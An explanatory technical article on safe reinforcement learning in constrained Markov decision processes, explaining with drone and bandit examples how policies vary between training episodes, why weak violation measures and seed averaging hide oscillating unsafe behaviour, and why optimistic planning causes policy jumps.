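# Episode-to-episode variability in safe reinforcement learning and why it matters for deployed control systems

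## Safe learning over repeated episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error. The program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward over many trials. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which must stay under a fixed limit. The cost might count collisions, or measure wear on a motor or the time a vehicle spends outside its lane. For a large and widely used class of algorithms, most known guarantees cover only the total cost over all of training. Behaviour can still vary widely from one trial to the next, and on a physical machine that variation has its own consequences.

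Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, give the case of a drone or an autonomous vehicle that has to stay inside the boundaries of a track in every trial while it learns. If the vehicle hits a wall in one trial, overly careful driving in the next does not undo the damage. In a sum, though, it does. Suppose the limit is 0.3 expected wall contacts per trial, and the vehicle alternates between a reckless way of driving with 0.6 expected contacts and a timid one with none. The average is exactly 0.3, so the total violation is zero, yet the vehicle breaks the limit in every second trial. (Researchers call measures that permit this cancellation "weak" regret and violation, and measures that count only the bad trials "strong".)

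### States, policies and episodes

In the standard model, a state $s$ describes the system at one moment, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt. An action $a$ is a command to the system, such as a change of thrust. After each action, the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The learner does not know these probabilities at the start. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

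An episode is one run of the system from a starting state for $H$ steps, under one policy. Training consists of $K$ episodes. Before episode $k$ the algorithm picks a policy $\pi_k$ from the data of the $k-1$ episodes so far, then runs it for $H$ steps and records the states, actions and rewards. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe this protocol in a tutorial on the field, and measure a policy by the total reward it collects on average:

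$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

The expected cost $V_c(\pi)$ is the same sum with the cost $c_h$ in place of the reward $r_h$. Theorists usually scale the reward and cost to lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so each totals between 0 and $H$ over an episode.

Variability between episodes is a change in expected reward, expected cost or actions from $\pi_k$ to $\pi_{k+1}$, caused by the learning algorithm. In a log of training runs, it looks like noise under a fixed policy. A drone that flies the same policy twice will take different paths because gusts and sensor noise differ, but $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ stay the same because they are expectations.

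### The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a decision problem that maximises expected reward while expected cost stays at or below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, limit the expected total cost to $d$. Müller and colleagues instead reward the system for safe behaviour and require the expected total reward to stay above a threshold. Their constraint becomes a cost limit if the cost at each step is one minus the safety reward and $d$ is $H$ minus the threshold.

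The limit applies to an average over all the runs a policy might produce, so a policy can satisfy it and still have a bad run. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, treats two stricter kinds of constraint. "Almost sure" constraints keep the total cost within budget on every possible run, and "anytime" constraints keep the running total within budget at every moment of every run. One can also impose a limit on each step, but Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, point out that this may be overly conservative. For example, a drone may draw a lot of power for a moment without harm as long as it doesn't empty its battery, so a limit on the episode's total is a better fit.

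How hard the problem is depends on how much room the limit leaves. The Slater gap measures the room:

$$\xi = \max_\pi \, \big(d - V_c(\pi)\big).$$

The margin $\xi$ is the amount by which the safest policy keeps cost below the limit. Most theory assumes that $\xi$ is above zero. If it were zero, even the safest policy would have a cost equal to the limit, and a learner with imperfect estimates would have no room for error.

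### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A decision problem without a cost limit always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. With a cost limit, there may be no such policy. For example, suppose a drone meets one corner per episode and can either cut it or go wide. Cutting the corner earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, because the drone crosses the boundary. Going wide earns a reward of 0.4 and incurs no cost. The cost limit is $d = 0.3$.

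Cutting the corner every time has an expected cost of 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.3. Going wide every time is safe and earns 0.4. If the policy instead cuts the corner with probability $q$, its expected cost is $q$ and its expected reward is $q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.6q$. The best choice is therefore $q = 0.3$, the largest value the limit allows, which earns 0.58, compared with 0.4 for the best deterministic policy within the limit.

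With more than one state, the best amount of randomness also depends on where the system starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis (2020)*, a blog post, describes a problem with a left state and a right state in which only the first step counts and the average cost must not exceed zero. From the left, staying has no reward or cost, while moving right has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Starting on the right has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If the system starts on the left 80% of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 0.75 and earns an average reward of 0.4, twice that of the best permitted deterministic policy. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, the best probability of staying drops to one third. Using that policy when 80% of starts are on the left would break the limit.

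In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) attribute the difficulty to the failure of Bellman's principle, which lets one find the best action in each state by working backwards from the last step. The cost an action may incur in one state depends on the cost the policy incurs in all the others, so one cannot choose the best action for each state separately.

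Engineers have reasons to dislike the result. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. According to the blog post, randomised decisions raise problems of accountability and explainability, and controlled pseudorandom numbers would only make a decision reproducible afterwards. But finding the best deterministic policy under a cost limit is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time, although McMahan shows how to get close to the best efficiently. Much of the theory therefore accepts randomised policies. Under such a policy, the drone at the corner crosses the boundary in about three episodes out of ten for as long as it flies, even though the policy never changes. An observer who saw only the crossings might mistake them for instability in the learning.

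### Learning on the real system

Whether variability during training matters depends on where the training happens. In a simulator, a learner can sample the next state from any state and action, and a virtual drone can crash repeatedly without damage. Only the finished policy runs on the hardware, so it doesn't matter how erratic the earlier policies were.

Simulation is now fast enough to train some control policies in seconds. *Crazyflow (2026)*, a drone simulator that runs on graphics processors, took about 12 seconds to train a policy that commands the rotors directly. On a real drone, the policy had a position error of about 14 centimetres. In another test, researchers threw a drone into the air and trained a policy in the simulator while the drone fell. The policy stabilised the drone before it hit the ground in 17 of 20 attempts.

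In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue for learning on the real drone because conditions change after training. Engineers typically train a policy in simulation and then freeze it. A frozen policy needs wide safety margins to cope with worn parts, a draining battery and stronger wind, and these margins reduce performance. Their drone kept learning in flight and raised its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flying. They also warn that at the edge of stability, even minor deviations can make the drone crash.

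Online learning means that the data come only from running policies on the system, so every policy the algorithm tries is a policy the machine carries out. Liu and colleagues note that even temporary unsafe actions can then cause accidents or damage equipment. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, a guarantee that no unsafe policy will ever run during training is typically out of reach, according to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning (2025)*. The natural requirement for a real machine is nonetheless a limit on each policy separately:

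$$V_c(\pi_k) \le d \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) adopts this requirement for problems such as a remote-controlled race car that must learn its route around a row of tyres. The requirement deliberately allows poor reward during learning, but cost must stay within the limit in every episode.

### Confidence widths, optimism and the Lagrangian

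An online learner has to act on estimates, and it needs to know how far to trust them. Let $n_k(s,a)$ be the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ before episode $k$. The confidence width is the distance within which the true reward or cost lies from the estimate with high probability. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Efroni and colleagues use

$$w_k(s,a) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{\max(n_k(s,a),\,1)}}.$$

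Taken at face value, the formula gives a width of 0.2 after 25 visits and 0.02 after 2,500. Halving the width takes four times the data, and an action that the learner avoids keeps a wide interval indefinitely. (The probabilities of moving between states need widths too, which algorithms often fold into the same term.)

Optimism is planning as if the unknown quantities had the most favourable values the data allow. With $\hat r_k$ and $\hat c_k$ for the estimates, an optimistic learner plans with

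$$\tilde r_k = \hat r_k + w_k, \qquad \tilde c_k = \hat c_k - w_k.$$

To encourage exploration, the planner rates rarely tried actions above their estimates, so the learner tries them and finds out how good they are. Efroni and colleagues require that the truly best policy always stay in the set the planner allows, and that the planner never underestimate a policy's value.

A pessimistic algorithm instead plans as if the unknown costs were as high as the data allow, $\bar c_k = \hat c_k + w_k$. Suppose that, in the drone's corner, 25 visits have given a third manoeuvre an estimated cost of 0.4, with a width of 0.2. The optimistic figure is 0.2, under the limit of 0.3, so the drone may fly the manoeuvre in every episode. The pessimistic figure is 0.6, which rules that out. If the estimate is still 0.4 after 2,500 visits, the figures are 0.38 and 0.42, and both approaches rule out flying the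 manoeuvre in every episode. An algorithm can also combine the two, as Kitamura and colleagues do, with optimism about reward and pessimism about cost.

The Lagrangian deals with the limit itself, and it would be useful even to a learner with perfect knowledge. It folds the cost into the reward at an adjustable price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

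For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, this is an ordinary problem with the single reward $r - \lambda c$, which standard methods solve quickly. A primal-dual method updates the policy and the multiplier in turn or together, raising the multiplier when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Efroni and colleagues describe this as a two-player game in which one player picks the policy to make $L$ large and the other picks $\lambda$ to make it small. If a policy exceeds the limit, the second player can drive $L$ down without bound, so the first player's best move is the solution of the CMDP.

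As the blog post points out, knowing the right multiplier does not give you the right policy. In the corner example, with multiplier $\lambda$, cutting the corner is worth $1 - \lambda$ and going wide is worth 0.4. The best response is to cut the corner every time if $\lambda$ is below 0.6, and to go wide every time if it is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, every mixture of the two is equally good, so the multiplier alone does not identify the correct one. This also causes cycling, in which a multiplier that keeps overshooting sends the policy back and forth between unsafe and safe.

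The Slater gap $\xi$ gives an upper bound on the optimal multiplier $\lambda$. At this multiplier, the optimal policy maximizes $L$, and its $L$ equals its reward. A policy with margin $\xi$ has an $L$ equal to its reward plus $\lambda\xi$. So $\lambda$ is at most the difference between the optimal policy's reward and this policy's reward, divided by $\xi$. For the drone, the bound is $(0.58 - 0.4)/0.3 = 0.6$, which equals the optimal multiplier. When the margin is small, the bound is loose and the multiplier may have to change a lot to reach its optimal value.

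An "optimistic gradient" method updates quantities such as $\pi$ and $\lambda$ by extrapolating the next gradient, the direction of steepest change, from the last two. Despite the name, it does not involve optimism about uncertainty, and it applies just as well when every reward, cost and probability is known exactly.

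## How change between episodes is measured, and how averages hide it

In reinforcement learning, "variance" can mean noise under a fixed policy, changes of policy within a training run, or differences between runs. Two runs of the same algorithm can produce different results because they started from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) built separate measures for each kind of variance in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

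### Splitting the variance

Pick one of the $K$ episodes of a training run at random, and let $C$ be the cost it actually incurred. The variance of $C$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid \pi)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(V_c(\pi)\big).$$

The first term is the noise under a fixed policy, averaged over the policies that ran. The second is the spread in expected cost across those policies, which is the term relevant to variability between episodes.

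The total variance doesn't show how much comes from noise under a fixed policy and how much comes from changes in the policy. The drone's best policy cuts the corner with probability 0.3. An episode's cost is 1 if the drone cuts the corner and 0 otherwise, so the variance is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, all of it noise under a fixed policy. If the drone instead alternates between a policy that cuts the corner with probability 0.6 and one that never does, the first term drops to 0.12, the average of 0.24 and 0. The second term rises from 0 to 0.09, so the total is still 0.21.

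Estimating the second term requires running each policy several times, because a training log often holds only one episode per policy. Suppose the cost under any fixed policy has a standard deviation of 5. The difference between two single episodes then has a standard deviation of about 7 from noise alone, which is enough to hide a real jump of 8. With 128 episodes per policy, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to about 0.6. *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), averages over 128 episodes, but only for the final policy of each run. On a real machine, the same test would require running a possibly unsafe policy 128 times.

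Noise under a fixed policy matters in its own right. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. Its expected reward equals that of a robot that cooks a decent breakfast every day. They ran trained policies 256 times each and measured the typical distance from the median reward. On a simulated four-legged robot with noisy actions, the distance was about 119 for a popular algorithm called SAC and 0.87 for an evolutionary method. On a simulated running robot, the two were close, at 210 and 182. (A low figure isn't good in itself, since a robot that stands still is also very consistent.)

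Differences between seeds can be just as large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs with identical settings into two groups of five and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained one algorithm with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. On some tasks, a few runs that never learned anything caused most of the variance. Changes to the network and the training method cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three.

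Runs with different seeds can agree with each other even when each run is unsteady. For example, ten runs could rise and fall together and match at every episode. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) therefore treats stability within each run as a separate goal from agreement between seeds.

### Measuring change within one run

The most direct measure is the change in expected cost, $V_c(\pi_{k+1}) - V_c(\pi_k)$, or the same change in reward. Chan and colleagues average the worst few percent of all changes in reward from one evaluation to the next. For cost, one would average the largest increases. Chan and colleagues also measure how far performance has fallen from its best level so far, which reveals a slow decline made of many small steps.

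Chan and colleagues note that evaluation frequency leaves most of their measures unbiased only if performance has no cyclical pattern. This matters for safe learning because a cycling Lagrange multiplier produces such a pattern. If expected cost alternates between 14 and 6 from one policy to the next and the engineer evaluates every tenth policy, the recorded cost will be either always 14 or always 6.

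There is no agreed standard for measuring change between episodes. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* and propose their own measures of how far performance degrades during a run. They are concerned that researchers usually report the last policy or the best of those they evaluated, either of which can perform much worse than the best policy of the run. *StepSafe* (2026), a method for learning when to intervene for safety, reports the mean absolute change in its score between consecutive evaluations. This is close to measuring the change between episodes, but the evaluations are ten training updates apart.

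Another approach is to measure how much a single update could change the reward. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found that one update to a policy's parameters can lead to a wide range of rewards. To measure this range, researchers update many copies of the same policy once, each with a different random sample of the training data, and test the results. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, did this for PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each update. The standard deviation of the reward after one update ranged from about 106 on one simulated robot to 799 on another, a two-legged walker. A penalty on extreme outcomes cut the walker's figure to 196, but raised a third robot's from 265 to 413. If each updated policy was tested for only one episode, these figures also include the variation between episodes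 of the same policy.

One can also compare the policies themselves. In each state, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measure how much probability moves from some actions to others:

$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)\big|.$$

The average difference between two policies across states is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. For algorithms that learned Atari games, the preferred action changed in roughly 10% of states after a single update. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates such a change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) attributes part of this to the network,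 because training it on some states also changes its output for others.

A policy can therefore change a great deal while its expected reward stays flat. Conversely, if the policy's only change is to accelerate instead of brake in the one state just before a wall, the average distance is tiny but the cost is large. For continuous commands, the formula also doesn't measure how different two actions are. Under deterministic policies, a change in thrust from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as much as a change from 0 to 1.

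The crudest measure is the switching cost, the number of times the running policy changes, regardless of how large each change is. Some algorithms provably keep this number low.

### Weak and strong violation

Most theory on constrained problems instead uses weak and strong totals, as in the example of the vehicle on a track. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define both. Write $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. The weak and strong violation are

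$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_c(\pi_k) - d\big]_+.$$

Regret is the reward lost by not running the best safe policy $\pi^*$ from the start. Its weak and strong versions are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k)\big]_+.$$

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the expected cost alternates between 14 and 6 over 1,000 episodes. Half the episodes add $+4$ to the weak violation and half add $-4$, so it is 0. The strong violation includes only the 500 unsafe episodes, so it is $500 \times 4 = 2{,}000$. Efroni and colleagues call the offsetting in the weak violation "error cancellation". It can affect regret at the same time, because an unsafe policy may get more reward than $\pi^*$ and an overly cautious one may get less.

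Theorists usually want a sublinear bound, meaning the total grows more slowly than $K$, so the error per episode tends to zero. The alternating run fully meets this criterion for weak violation. According to Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, the cancellation comes from real oscillation in the algorithms, so a better proof would not remove it.

Which algorithm performs better can depend on the measure. In a 2024 experiment, Müller and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual algorithm and a damped version on a small random problem with five states and five actions. The standard algorithm did better on weak regret, but the damped version did better on strong regret. The standard algorithm's weak regret was sometimes negative because its policies were unsafe on average and so collected more reward than the best safe policy. Plots of individual episodes showed that its violations were continuing,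 even though its strong regret looked as if it might level off.

Strong violation is the better safety measure, but it doesn't measure variability. The table compares four hypothetical runs of 1,000 episodes, all with a limit of 10.

| Expected cost | Variance of $V_c$ | Mean size of jump | Policy changes | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alternates between 14 and 6 | 16 | 8 | 999 | 0 | 2,000 |
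| 14 for 500 episodes, then 6 | 16 | 0.008 | 1 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Alternates between 10 and 2 | 16 | 8 | 999 | −4,000 | 0 |
| Always 10, one policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two runs have the same strong violation, though one swings constantly and the other changes only once. The run that alternates between 10 and 2 has no strong violation because every episode is within the limit, yet its jumps are as large as those of the first run. Strong regret would reflect those swings if the low-cost episodes earned less reward than $\pi^*$. But if a drone passes a pillar on the left in one episode and on the right in the next, with equal reward and cost, only a measure of the policy or the actions will detect the change.

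### From a total to a number of bad episodes

A bound on strong violation does limit how many episodes can be badly unsafe. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes whose expected cost exceeds the limit by at least $\varepsilon$. Each adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the strong violation, and no other episode can subtract from it. If the strong violation is at most $R$, then

$$\varepsilon N_\varepsilon \le R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N_\varepsilon \le \frac{R}{\varepsilon}.$$

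For the alternating run, $R = 2{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 4$ give an upper bound of 500 episodes, which is the true number. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is 2,000 episodes, twice as many as the run contains, so it is uninformative.

This bound becomes useful when $R$ grows slowly with the number of episodes, $K$. If $R = 10\sqrt{K}$, for example, at most 1,000 of 10,000 episodes (10%) can exceed the limit by 1 or more, and at most 10,000 of a million (1%). A bound on weak violation does not limit this count.

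Some experimenters report the percentage of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit, as *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. This percentage is easy to interpret, but a policy just over the limit counts the same as one far beyond it.

### Why a safe mixture can contain no safe average policy

Many primal-dual algorithms come with a guarantee for a mixture policy, which draws one of the $K$ training policies at random and runs it. With equal chances, its expected cost is

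$$V_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_c(\pi_k).$$

Subtracting $d$ from the right-hand side gives the weak violation divided by $K$, so the guarantee is the weak bound in another form. In the alternating run, the mixture has an expected cost of exactly 10, but half of its policies have an expected cost of 14 and the other half 6.

Some safety guarantees apply only to a mixture, which runs one policy drawn at random from those produced during training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the mixture satisfies the constraint only on average over the draws, so the policy that runs may violate it badly. The mixture also requires storing every policy from training, which takes a lot of memory when each is a large neural network. In practice, engineers tend to deploy the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

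The best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise anyway, but how far this justifies the mixture depends on when the policy is drawn. If a new policy is drawn before every episode, the expected cost of each episode is 10 before the draw, and the mixture meets the limit in the same sense as any randomised policy. However, the machine's behaviour keeps changing between episodes for as long as it operates. If the policy is drawn only once, at deployment, there is a 50% chance that the machine runs a policy with an expected cost of 14 in every episode from then on.

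### How averaging over seeds hides oscillation

Learning curves usually show an average over several runs. Suppose one run has costs of 14, 6, 14, 6 and another has 6, 14, 6, 14. Their average is a flat line at 10. Real runs rarely cancel exactly, but their cycles need not line up. If each run's cost follows a smooth wave of height 4 around the limit, starting at a random point in the cycle, the average over $n$ runs has a typical height of about $4/\sqrt{n}$, or roughly 1.3 for ten runs. Averaging over more runs therefore hides more of the oscillation, even though it gives a better estimate of the average cost.

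The shaded band that researchers often draw around the average curve helps only partly. It would look the same whether half the runs stayed at 14 and half at 6 or every run kept swinging between the two. The individual curves would distinguish these cases, and Bjorck and colleagues plot theirs beneath the averages.

Smoothing also hides variation within a single run. A moving average over any even number of episodes turns the alternating costs into a constant 10. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), for example, scores each of its 50 seeds by the last point of a smoothed curve, but also reports the spread over the last 20 evaluations. The median standard deviation within a seed was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for variants of DQN, an older algorithm, and at most 0.6 for the study's own method.

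Testing only the final policy has a related problem, because the result depends on where in the cycle training stopped. Over many seeds, final costs of 14 and 6 again average 10. Tomilin and colleagues use ten seeds because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. More seeds make the mean more reliable but can't show what happened between evaluations, so the separate figures in *CRAX* on violations during training are more informative here.

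### Bounds that hold in every episode

Even a small number of bad episodes can include a very bad one late in training. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) introduced a guarantee called uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of episodes with an error above $\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to online CMDPs. Uniform-PAC still doesn't limit when the bad episodes occur.

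Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) go further in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, for problems without a cost limit. They require that, with high probability, the reward lost in every episode $k$ is at most $F(k)$, where $F$ eventually shrinks. Once $F$ is decreasing, the policies in episodes $k$ and $k+1$ both have expected rewards between $V_r(\pi^*) - F(k)$ and $V_r(\pi^*)$, so the jump in expected reward between them is at most $F(k)$. With $F(k) = 10/\sqrt{k}$, no jump after episode 10,000 can exceed 0.1. However, their algorithm for multi-step problems has to enumerate every deterministic policy, which is feasible only for tiny problems.

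A bound can also be computed from the data during training. In *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018), the algorithm outputs a certificate before each episode that bounds how far its next policy can be from the best, so that a person can intervene. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, suggests letting a policy run only when this bound is small enough.

None of these works directly bounds the jump in cost, $|V_c(\pi_{k+1}) - V_c(\pi_k)|$, in a CMDP. A limit on each episode is not enough, since the cost could still move anywhere between 0 and $d$. But a limit on the lost reward closes the gap if the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ is above zero. The argument that bounded the multiplier earlier also shows that every policy satisfies

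$$d - V_c(\pi) \le \frac{V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi)}{\lambda^*}.$$

If every policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ in reward and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$, the cost can change by at most $\varepsilon(1 + 1/\lambda^*)$ between policies. When $\lambda^*$ is close to zero, a more cautious policy loses almost no reward, so the cost can still swing widely below the limit.

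## Why optimistic planning makes the policy jump

An optimistic algorithm can leave a safe policy, run an unsafe one for a few episodes and then switch back, even if its estimates are perfectly accurate. For example, the OptCMDP algorithm of Efroni and colleagues has no Lagrange multiplier, so its jumps come only from planning under uncertainty.

### One episode of OptCMDP

OptCMDP computes a new policy before every episode, using all the data so far:

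1. Count how often each action has occurred in each state, and average the rewards, costs and next states that followed.
2. Put a confidence interval around each average.
3. Among all models of the system that fit inside the intervals, find the most favourable one, together with the policy that earns the most reward in it while keeping cost within the limit.
4. Run that policy for $H$ steps and add the new data to the counts.

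The third step is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The action probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ don't fit this form, because the chance of reaching a later state depends on products of them. The planner therefore works with the occupancy measure $\mu_h(s,a)$, the probability that the system is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. In these terms, reward and cost are both weighted sums:

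$$V_r(\pi) = \sum_{h,s,a} \mu_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a), \qquad V_c(\pi) = \sum_{h,s,a} \mu_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le d.$$

The other constraints make the probability of entering a state equal the total probability of acting in it. Dividing $\mu_h(s,a)$ by that total for state $s$ gives the policy.

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the planner has to choose them too, which would mean multiplying them by the occupancy measure. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) shows that, in problems without a cost limit, the planner can avoid this multiplication by directly choosing the probability of each combination of state, action and next state. It also proves that searching for the most favourable model is equivalent to planning with the average model and adding a bonus to each action. The bonus is the most that expected future reward could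 rise if the transition probabilities moved within their confidence set. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, each with an estimated probability of one half that may be off by 0.1. The action is worth 5 under the average model and 6 under the most favourable one, so the bonus is 1.

### Corners of the feasible set

The occupancy measures that satisfy all the constraints form a shape with flat faces and corners, and a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner. New data about costs and transitions shift the faces, so each corner drifts gradually. The same corner usually stays optimal as new data arrive. But if two corners are nearly tied, a tiny change in the estimates can move the solution from one to the other, and the two policies may behave completely differently.

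*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) analyses both kinds of movement in a simpler problem without states. In each round, a learner picks a point, such as the doses of several drugs, and observes a noisy benefit and noisy side effects. In one example, the learner maximises $x_1 + 2x_2$ with $0 \le x_2 \le x_1 \le 1$, and must also keep $x_2 \le 0.5$, a limit it doesn't know at first. The best safe point is $(1, 0.5)$, with a reward of 2. While the data are still consistent with the second drug being half as harmful as it really is, the point $(1, 1)$ looks safe and has a reward of 3, so an optimistic learner may choose it and exceed the real limit by 0.5.

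Chen and colleagues prove that the learner can choose this wrong corner only while its uncertainty there is at least 0.5. Over $T$ rounds, the number of visits to wrong corners grows only with the square of $\log T$. Later, the learner mostly stays near the right corner, although after $t$ rounds it knows the location only to within about $1/\sqrt{t}$.

### Two policies, one of them unsafe

The jumps are easiest to follow with only two policies. Policy A has a reward of 0.6, a cost of 0.2 and 100 past trials, and policy B has a reward of 0.4, a cost of 0.5 and 9 past trials. A is better on both reward and cost, and B is unsafe because its cost exceeds the limit of 0.3. Suppose every estimate equals the true value and the confidence width after $n$ trials is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

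The planner discards any policy whose optimistic cost exceeds the limit and runs the remaining policy with the highest optimistic reward. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) analyses the same rule. A linear program could also mix the two policies, but mixing has no advantage as long as both optimistic costs are below 0.3.

| Trials of A | Trials of B | Optimistic reward of A | Optimistic reward of B | Optimistic cost of B | What runs next |
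|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0.7000 | 0.7333 | 0.1667 | B for 3 episodes |
| 100 | 12 | 0.7000 | 0.6887 | 0.2113 | A for 28 episodes |
| 128 | 12 | 0.6884 | 0.6887 | 0.2113 | B for 1 episode |
| 128 | 13 | 0.6884 | 0.6774 | 0.2226 | A for 40 episodes |
| 168 | 13 | 0.6772 | 0.6774 | 0.2226 | B for 1 episode |

B starts with the higher optimistic reward because its interval is wide. After three trials of B, the interval has narrowed enough that A has the higher optimistic reward. A's bonus then shrinks with every episode until B leads again by 0.0003. The planner switches back to B, and the expected cost jumps from 0.2 to 0.5.

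In the linear program, let $x$ be the share of episodes that use B. The optimistic reward is $0.700 + 0.033x$ at first, which is largest at $x = 1$. Three episodes later it is $0.700 - 0.011x$, which is largest at $x = 0$. The slope changed by less than 0.05, but the solution moved from one end of the range to the other.

The planner favors B because its reward estimate is optimistic, but the constraint permits B only because its cost estimate is optimistic too. If the planner knew both costs exactly, it would still favor B, but it would have to keep the mixture's expected cost, $0.2 + 0.3x$, within 0.3. It would therefore use B at most a third of the time, which would put the expected cost exactly at the limit. With a pessimistic cost estimate, B's cost would be 0.83 and the planner would not run it at all.

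B remains possibly safe while $0.5 - 1/\sqrt{n} \le 0.3$, or until it has had more than 25 trials. In this example, its optimistic reward can no longer exceed A's at the same point, because its true reward is also 0.2 below A's. The planner therefore runs B 16 more times, the last when A has had about 58,800 trials. The jumps in expected cost become rarer, but because the two policies are so different, the last jump is as large as the first.

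In a real CMDP, each confidence width applies to an action in a particular state, and two policies that share most of their actions also share most of their data. A jump in the policy therefore typically comes from a few rarely tried actions.

### Why neglected policies keep coming back

Many optimistic algorithms also widen their intervals slowly over time, because a longer run gives more chances for some interval to miss the true value. Suppose the width in episode $k$ is $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. B then looks possibly safe until it has had about $25 \ln k$ trials, which is 173 at episode 1,000 and 345 at episode 1,000,000. The planner can therefore never exclude B permanently, and an unused policy becomes more attractive over time. An algorithm that knows the total number of episodes $K$ in advance can use $\ln K$ throughout. Its intervals start wider but do not widen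 over time, so the planner returns to unused policies only because the bonus of the policy it currently prefers shrinks.

Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, study how long these returns to bad policies last in problems that have no cost limit and never restart. They regard the returns themselves as generally inevitable, since the learner has to make sure that seemingly bad actions really are bad. Standard algorithms for this setting keep a policy until the number of visits to some state and action has doubled. In a run of one such algorithm, KLUCRL, the bad periods grew longer as learning went on.

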